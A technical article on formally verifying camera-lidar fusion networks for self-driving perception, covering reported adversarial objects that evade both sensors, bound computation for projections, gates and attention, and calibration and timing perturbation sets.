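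Late fusion with fixed rules still depends on at least one sensor being right. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of objects designed to evade both sensors at once. The tests used the fusion software of Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems that combine detections by hard-coded rules. The software missed the objects in more than 91% of trials across three types of object, each tested in 100 KITTI scenes. Cao and colleagues designed the objects with full knowledge of the software, but objects made for one fusion system also evaded another about 75% of the time.

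They then 3D-printed the objects. With a real lidar mounted on a vehicle, one object went undetected in 107 of 108 frames, and in a miniature scene both sensors missed the object at 85% to 90% of the positions tested. In a driving simulator, Apollo hit the altered traffic cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. Accepting detections from either sensor would not have prevented those collisions, because neither detector found the cone.

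## Why layer-by-layer verification stops at the fusion step

Fixed fusion rules let engineers certify the camera and lidar detectors separately. If a network learns to merge the two sensors' data, a deterministic verifier has to carry bounds through both branches and the step that joins them. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a deterministic certificate for a network that fuses camera and lidar data. The closest result is the robustness radius that Yang and colleagues proved for classifiers with two inputs and tested on video with sound or optical flow.

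### What happens where the sensors meet

PointPainting is an early-fusion design that copies image labels to the lidar points. Its lidar detector runs as usual on the labelled points, which each carry a few extra numbers.

CLOCs, a late-fusion design, pairs each camera box with the projected lidar boxes that overlap it. A small network computes a new score from each pair's IoU and existing scores. A verifier would have to bound the IoU, which is a ratio of two areas that both depend on uncertain boxes.

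Intermediate fusion joins the features inside the network. BEVFusion, published by a team at MIT in 2022, does this in a top-down grid. Its lidar branch is a voxel network. For each image feature, its camera branch estimates a probability for each of a series of distances. It multiplies the feature by each probability, places the results along the pixel's line of sight and adds up the results in each grid cell. The BEVFusion paper reports about two million placed camera features per scene. A convolutional network then processes the camera and lidar grids together.

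TransFusion, also from 2022, uses attention instead. It picks likely object positions from the lidar grid and describes each with a list of numbers called a query. It compares each query with the image features around the spot where the object should appear, weights better matches more heavily, and uses the weighted average of those features to refine the object's bounding box.

These steps are harder to verify when the lidar points can move than when only the image can change. If only the image changes, each point still lands on the same pixel, and copying that pixel's feature does not loosen its bounds. If the points move, PointPainting may copy features from different pixels. BEVFusion avoids that problem because the calibration alone determines where each camera feature goes in the grid, but its lidar points can still move into different voxels.

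### A lookup that moves with the lidar point

A camera without lens distortion shows a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead at the horizontal pixel position

u = u₀ + f·X/Z,

where u₀ is the image centre and f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000 and Z = 20, one metre to the side corresponds to 50 pixels. Shifting the point sideways by 10 centimetres therefore moves the lookup by 5 pixels. At 10 metres, the same shift moves it by 10 pixels.

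Bounding a point's position in the image is easy, because division by Z is smooth as long as the point stays in front of the camera. Bounding the feature that the network fetches at that position is harder. Suppose the feature is 0.9 at pixels that show a car and 0.1 at pixels that show the road beside it. If the network takes the nearest pixel, the fetched value jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 where the point crosses from road to car. At that border, a linear lower bound can be no higher than 0.1 and a linear upper bound no lower than 0.9, so the gap is at least 0.8 even if the point may move by only a tenth of a millimetre. A verifier could treat each side of the border separately, but m points near borders can give 2^m combinations, as with points that change cells.

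Many fusion networks interpolate instead. If the point lands a fraction t of the way from the road pixel to the car pixel, the fetched value is

(1 − t)·0.1 + t·0.9 = 0.1 + 0.8t.

A shift of 1 centimetre at 20 metres is half a pixel and changes the value by at most 0.4, while a shift of 1 millimetre changes it by at most 0.04. The bounds now tighten as the permitted shift shrinks, as linear relaxation requires. However, a permitted shift of 5 pixels either way covers about ten pixels, and the value can change slope at each one. If the image can change too, t multiplies features that are also uncertain.

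Ordinary lidar noise moves the lookup much less than this example suggests. The error is mostly in the measured distance, so the point moves along the laser beam and still projects to almost the same pixel in a camera close to the scanner. If the camera is 30 centimetres to the side of the scanner, a 2-centimetre error at 20 metres moves the lookup by about 0.015 pixels. A perturbation set that lets every coordinate vary equally would greatly overstate this movement.

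There is also an exact way to handle a changing lookup, which comes from a different problem. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, verify a network that locates 23 marked points on a parked aircraft. For each marked point, the network produces a map of 64 × 64 values and returns the position of the highest one. To check whether a disturbance can put the highest value in the wrong place, their verifier has to read the map at an unknown position. It gives each candidate position j a variable dⱼ that is either 0 or 1, requires exactly one of them to be 1, and writes the fetched value as

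Σ dⱼzⱼ,

where zⱼ is the map's value at position j. Because dⱼ takes only two values, four linear inequalities describe each product exactly, and a solver for mixed-integer linear programs can search all the positions at once.

Luo and Liu's problem starts with 23 × 4,096 = 94,208 of these variables. Discarding positions that cannot affect the answer leaves about 50 on average when the disturbances lie outside the aircraft, and roughly 800 to 2,000 when they overlap it. A KITTI camera image contains roughly 23,000 lidar points. If each could fetch any of four features, the program would need about 92,000 variables. These would be harder to discard, because a fusion network uses all the fetched features, not only the largest. The fetched features also have to pass through the rest of the detector, whereas the lookup is the last step in Luo and Liu's network.

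### Bounds for a moving camera

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) bounds the same kind of lookup for a camera that turns or shifts. Each pixel of the new image corresponds to a position in the old image. The formula for that position contains a division, as the lidar projection does, and interpolation then gives the pixel's value.

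The method encloses this value between linear functions of the camera's movement. Like DeepG, it fits lines to samples and then shifts them outwards to make them sound, but it uses up to two segments for each of the upper and lower bounds. Batten and colleagues had used joined segments for rotations and similar changes within the image plane, which involve no perspective. The same bounds should work for a lidar point that moves across a fixed image, although nobody appears to have tried this.

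The formula assumes a flat scene, such as a traffic sign or a runway. It fails for a car in front of a wall when the camera shifts sideways, because the car then hides a different part of the wall. If the camera only rotates about its own centre, the formula holds for any scene.

Durand and colleagues certified few images even for small classifiers. On handwritten digits, they certified 76% of cases for sideways turns of up to 1 degree, 57% for 3 degrees, 25% for 5 degrees and none for 10. On traffic signs, they certified nothing for any of six kinds of movement of up to 5 degrees or 1 metre, though 178 runs timed out. A classifier that recognises whether a runway is visible provably kept its answer in 16% of test images for movements of 10 centimetres and in 1% for rotations of 1 degree. The networks may still be right in some of the uncertified cases, because the bounds also include images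 that no camera movement produces.

Computing the bounds for rotations of up to 5 degrees in the image plane took 99 seconds per 32 × 32 pixel colour image, compared with 910 seconds for the earlier method. At the same speed per pixel, a KITTI image would take about 12 hours.

### Products in gates and attention

Some fusion networks have a gate, a learned weight g that sets how much each sensor contributes:

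fused feature = g·c + (1 − g)·l,

where c is the camera feature and l is the lidar feature. Suppose g lies in [0.4, 0.6] and both features lie in [0.8, 1]. The result is a weighted average, so it also lies in [0.8, 1]. Interval arithmetic puts each product in [0.32, 0.6] and their sum in [0.64, 1.2], because it ignores that g and 1 − g always add up to 1. The linear bounds for products that 3DVerifier needs for T-Nets keep g in both terms. When the two products are added, g cancels, and the bounds give exactly [0.8, 1].

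Gates can therefore be verified in principle, but the bounds loosen when both factors vary widely. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tightens them by splitting the range of one factor and bounding each part separately. Halving one range halves the largest gap between the bounds on the product. The paper's method, GenBaB, precomputes good splitting points and stores them in a table. It is part of α,β-CROWN and also covers division and transformers.

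The transformers in the verification competition are far simpler than a detector. Ladner and colleagues list two that classify small images with about 60% accuracy, and verifiers only have to consider changes of at most 1/255 to each pixel. The networks' designers replaced layer normalization, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with batch normalization, which divides by a fixed number.

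Attention multiplies one uncertain quantity by another twice. The network computes two lists of numbers from each image feature, a key and a value. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It then multiplies each value by its weight and sums the results. One set of these operations is called a head.

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proved that the difficulty of verifying transformers comes from the product of query and key. Finding the exact worst case for a single head is NP-hard when both can vary, even with only two features to attend to, but takes polynomial time when the query is fixed. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) instead attributes the difficulty to the softmax, and gives the tightest possible bound on it when only the ranges of the scores are known.

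In a version of TransFusion that takes its queries only from lidar, an attack on the camera image leaves the queries of the first fusion layer unchanged. A verifier could then compute the exact worst case for each head in that layer, given a range for each image feature. If the attack also changes the lidar data, the queries vary and the problem becomes hard. The problem is also hard in any later fusion layer, because its queries already contain camera information.

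A hard problem can still have good approximate bounds when the changes are small. The error in Ataei's bounds shrinks with the square of the permitted change. On the attention heads of the language model GPT-2, these bounds were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those from CROWN. CROWN bounds one operation at a time, so it adds the worst case for a head's attention weights to the worst case for the values they multiply, even if no single input causes both. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) also works on linear bounds for the query-key product. Neither method has a published test on a camera-lidar network.

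### One scene drives both inputs

A toy network shows what a verifier loses if it ignores that a turning car changes the image and the point cloud together. Let θ be the car's angle, scaled to run from −1 to 1, and suppose the two sensors give the inputs

camera: c = 0.5 + 0.4θ, within ±0.03

lidar: l = 0.5 − 0.4θ, within ±0.03.

The network applies a ReLU to each input and reports a car if

ReLU(c) + ReLU(l) − 0.8

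is positive. Taken separately, each input lies in [0.07, 0.93]. The lowest possible result is then 0.07 + 0.07 − 0.8 = −0.66, and the proof fails. That result combines a camera image of the car at θ = −1 with a lidar scan of it at θ = 1. If the verifier keeps θ in both bounds, the ReLUs pass the positive inputs on unchanged and θ cancels. The result is at least 1 − 0.06 − 0.8 = 0.14, and the proof succeeds.

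Splitting the range of θ also works. With six equal pieces, even separate intervals give a positive result of about 0.007 on each. But a scene with six unknowns, such as three angles and three distances, would need 6⁶ = 46,656 pieces at the same fineness, so keeping the shared unknowns helps much more as their number grows.

Verifiers can already do this. An engineer can add a first layer that computes both inputs from θ and the two small errors, which gives the verifier a network with three inputs. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), the new version of the competition's language for stating questions, allows networks with several inputs and questions about several networks at once. According to Ladner and colleagues, the tool PyRAT handles the new questions with zonotopes, shapes that describe many quantities in terms of shared unknowns like θ.

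The harder part is finding a formula that turns the angle of a real car into an image and a scan. For the camera, a second network can replace the formula. One benchmark in the competition joins an image generator to the controller of a taxiing aircraft, so the combined network takes only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) removes the last two, because they make a verifier consider images that the real camera would never produce. *Abstract Rendering* bounds the camera image without a generator. No published generator appears to produce matching camera and lidar data in a form that a verifier can use. A proof that relies on a generator would also cover only the generated data, not what the sensors record.

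Treating linked quantities separately also causes losses at the output. For the aircraft, the 23 located points together must give roughly the right position and heading. An earlier method set a separate limit for each point, while Luo and Liu allow any combination of errors that meets this overall requirement. The table shows their results with one object pasted beside the aircraft. "Passed testing" means that 100 random images from the perturbation set all met the requirement.

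| Permitted error in heading, sideways position and distance | Passed testing | Certified, joint limits | Certified, separate limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10°, 4 m, 20 m | 100% | 99.5% | 47.5% |
| 5°, 2 m, 10 m | 100% | 99.0% | 0% |
| 2°, 0.8 m, 4 m | 100% | 71.6% | 0% |
| 1°, 0.4 m, 2 m | 88.7% | 10.3% | 0% |

A car's bounding box could benefit in the same way, since the IoU bound of Huang and colleagues is loose partly because it allows errors in every direction at once. The two middle columns also show that joint limits are not enough on their own. At the strictest setting, most of the gap between 88.7% and 10.3% probably comes from loose bounds on the network itself. Luo and Liu's proof covers the located points. They derive the limits on those points from the permitted errors by a linear approximation, so the errors in the first column are approximate.

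### Calibration and timing errors

Every certificate needs a perturbation set, but researchers have not agreed on which combined disturbances the set should contain for two sensors. The calibration between camera and lidar may be slightly wrong, for instance after something knocks the camera. The sensors also record at different moments, because a lidar that turns ten times a second takes 100 milliseconds to complete a sweep, while a camera takes its picture almost instantly.

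The next table shows how far typical errors would move a lookup near the image centre, again with a focal length of 1,000 pixels.

| Error | At 10 m | At 20 m | At 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera angle wrong by 0.1° | 1.7 pixels | 1.7 pixels | 1.7 pixels |
| Camera position wrong by 1 cm | 1 pixel | 0.5 pixels | 0.25 pixels |
| 20 ms delay, other car crossing at 10 m/s | 20 pixels | 10 pixels | 5 pixels |
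| 20 ms delay, own car turning at 20° per second | 7 pixels | 7 pixels | 7 pixels |

Calibration errors and delays need different perturbation sets. A calibration error moves all the lookups together and has at most six unknowns: three angles and three distances. A delay moves each object by an amount that depends on that object's speed, so the number of unknowns grows with the number of moving objects. Letting every point move independently would cover both, but it would also include many scenes that neither error can cause, and the proof would almost certainly fail.

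Existing tools cover the calibration error best. The lookup position is a smooth function of the six unknowns, so the Taylor relaxation from 3DCertify can enclose it, and bounds like those of Durand and colleagues can enclose the interpolated feature. If a knock rotates the camera about its centre, Durand and colleagues' formula gives the changed image for any scene, except for the strip that enters the view at the edge.

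Certification also requires bounds on how large the errors can be. *Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) computes guaranteed bounds on position and orientation from a camera image of a target with known geometry. With such a target in view, this method could bound the camera's share of the calibration error, but it would not help with delays or with cars of unknown shape.

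A perturbation set can also look more realistic than it is. Luo and Liu's set contains every blend of an original image and up to four copies with people or vehicles pasted in. A blend halfway between two of these images can show a half-transparent person, but the set doesn't include an image of the same person standing one step to the left.

### Which obstacles are fundamental

Designers can avoid the jump in a nearest-pixel lookup by interpolating between pixels, but more computing power would not remove it. Finding out which calibration and timing errors are possible requires measurements of real sensors, so the certificate will always depend on those measurements, even with a better verifier.

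Products, large numbers of lookups and shared unknowns mainly increase the amount of computation needed. Ataei's hardness result means no efficient method can solve every attention problem exactly unless P = NP, but it does not rule out good bounds for small disturbances. The camera branch also adds a lot of computation. Massena and colleagues note that, for labelling images pixel by pixel, even the best-known verification competitions include only simple networks with fewer than a million parameters.

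Missing benchmarks are the easiest problem to fix. The 2026 competition includes "smart_turn_multimodal", a benchmark with one network and 50 questions, but its proposers had not supplied a description when Ladner and colleagues wrote their report. None of the benchmarks described in the report combines a camera with a lidar.

### The smallest network that looks feasible

The best network to start with seems to be a PointNet without T-Nets that classifies one object from 64 lidar points, each with a label copied from the image as in PointPainting. The simplest disturbance to certify against is an error in one calibration angle, which changes only the match between points and pixels. The image and the lidar points stay as recorded, so the image network runs only once and no point can move to another cell.

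In this case, a verifier can check every angle in the range without bounds, by running PointNet on each possible input. An error of up to 0.5 degrees either way moves each of the 64 points across about 17 pixels, so together they cross roughly 1,100 pixel borders. The input to PointNet changes only at these crossings. Those jumps defeat linear bounds, but they also leave only finitely many inputs to check, one for each interval between crossings. Running PointNet on all of them should take seconds.

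With errors in all three angles, the number of combinations grows quickly and bounds become useful. The network would then interpolate class scores instead of copying labels. Splitting each angle's range into 20 pieces of 0.05 degrees would require 20³ = 8,000 runs per object. 3DCertify's verifier needed 56 to 119 seconds for a 64-point cloud. At that speed, the runs would take 5 to 11 days on one machine, so we would need larger pieces or faster bounds.

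The same small network could also have a certificate against changes to the camera image. Massena and colleagues' image networks have a known Lipschitz constant L. A pixel keeps its label as long as the Euclidean change to the whole image stays below

m/(√2·L),

where m is the lead of its highest class score over the next. Changing several labels takes a larger attack, because the squares of these radii add up. Suppose the three least stable pixels on which points land have radii of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, and the attacker may change the image by 0.20. The first two need 0.10² + 0.15² = 0.0325, which is within the limit of 0.04, but adding the third would need 0.0725. At most two labels can change. A form of the bound for deleted points then applies to PointNet. Each pooled feature stays at or above its third-largest original value, and at or below the largest value that any point could give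 with any label. With four possible labels, computing these limits takes 256 runs of PointNet's small first network.

The check of a single calibration angle extends to a full detector because it only requires running the network. It would cover cell assignment, sparse convolutions and non-maximum suppression without any relaxation, as long as the detector makes no random choices. As the angle changes, the 23,000 points in a KITTI image would cross about 400,000 pixel borders, but the detector would need to rerun only when a point's label changes, which happens mainly at the outlines of objects.
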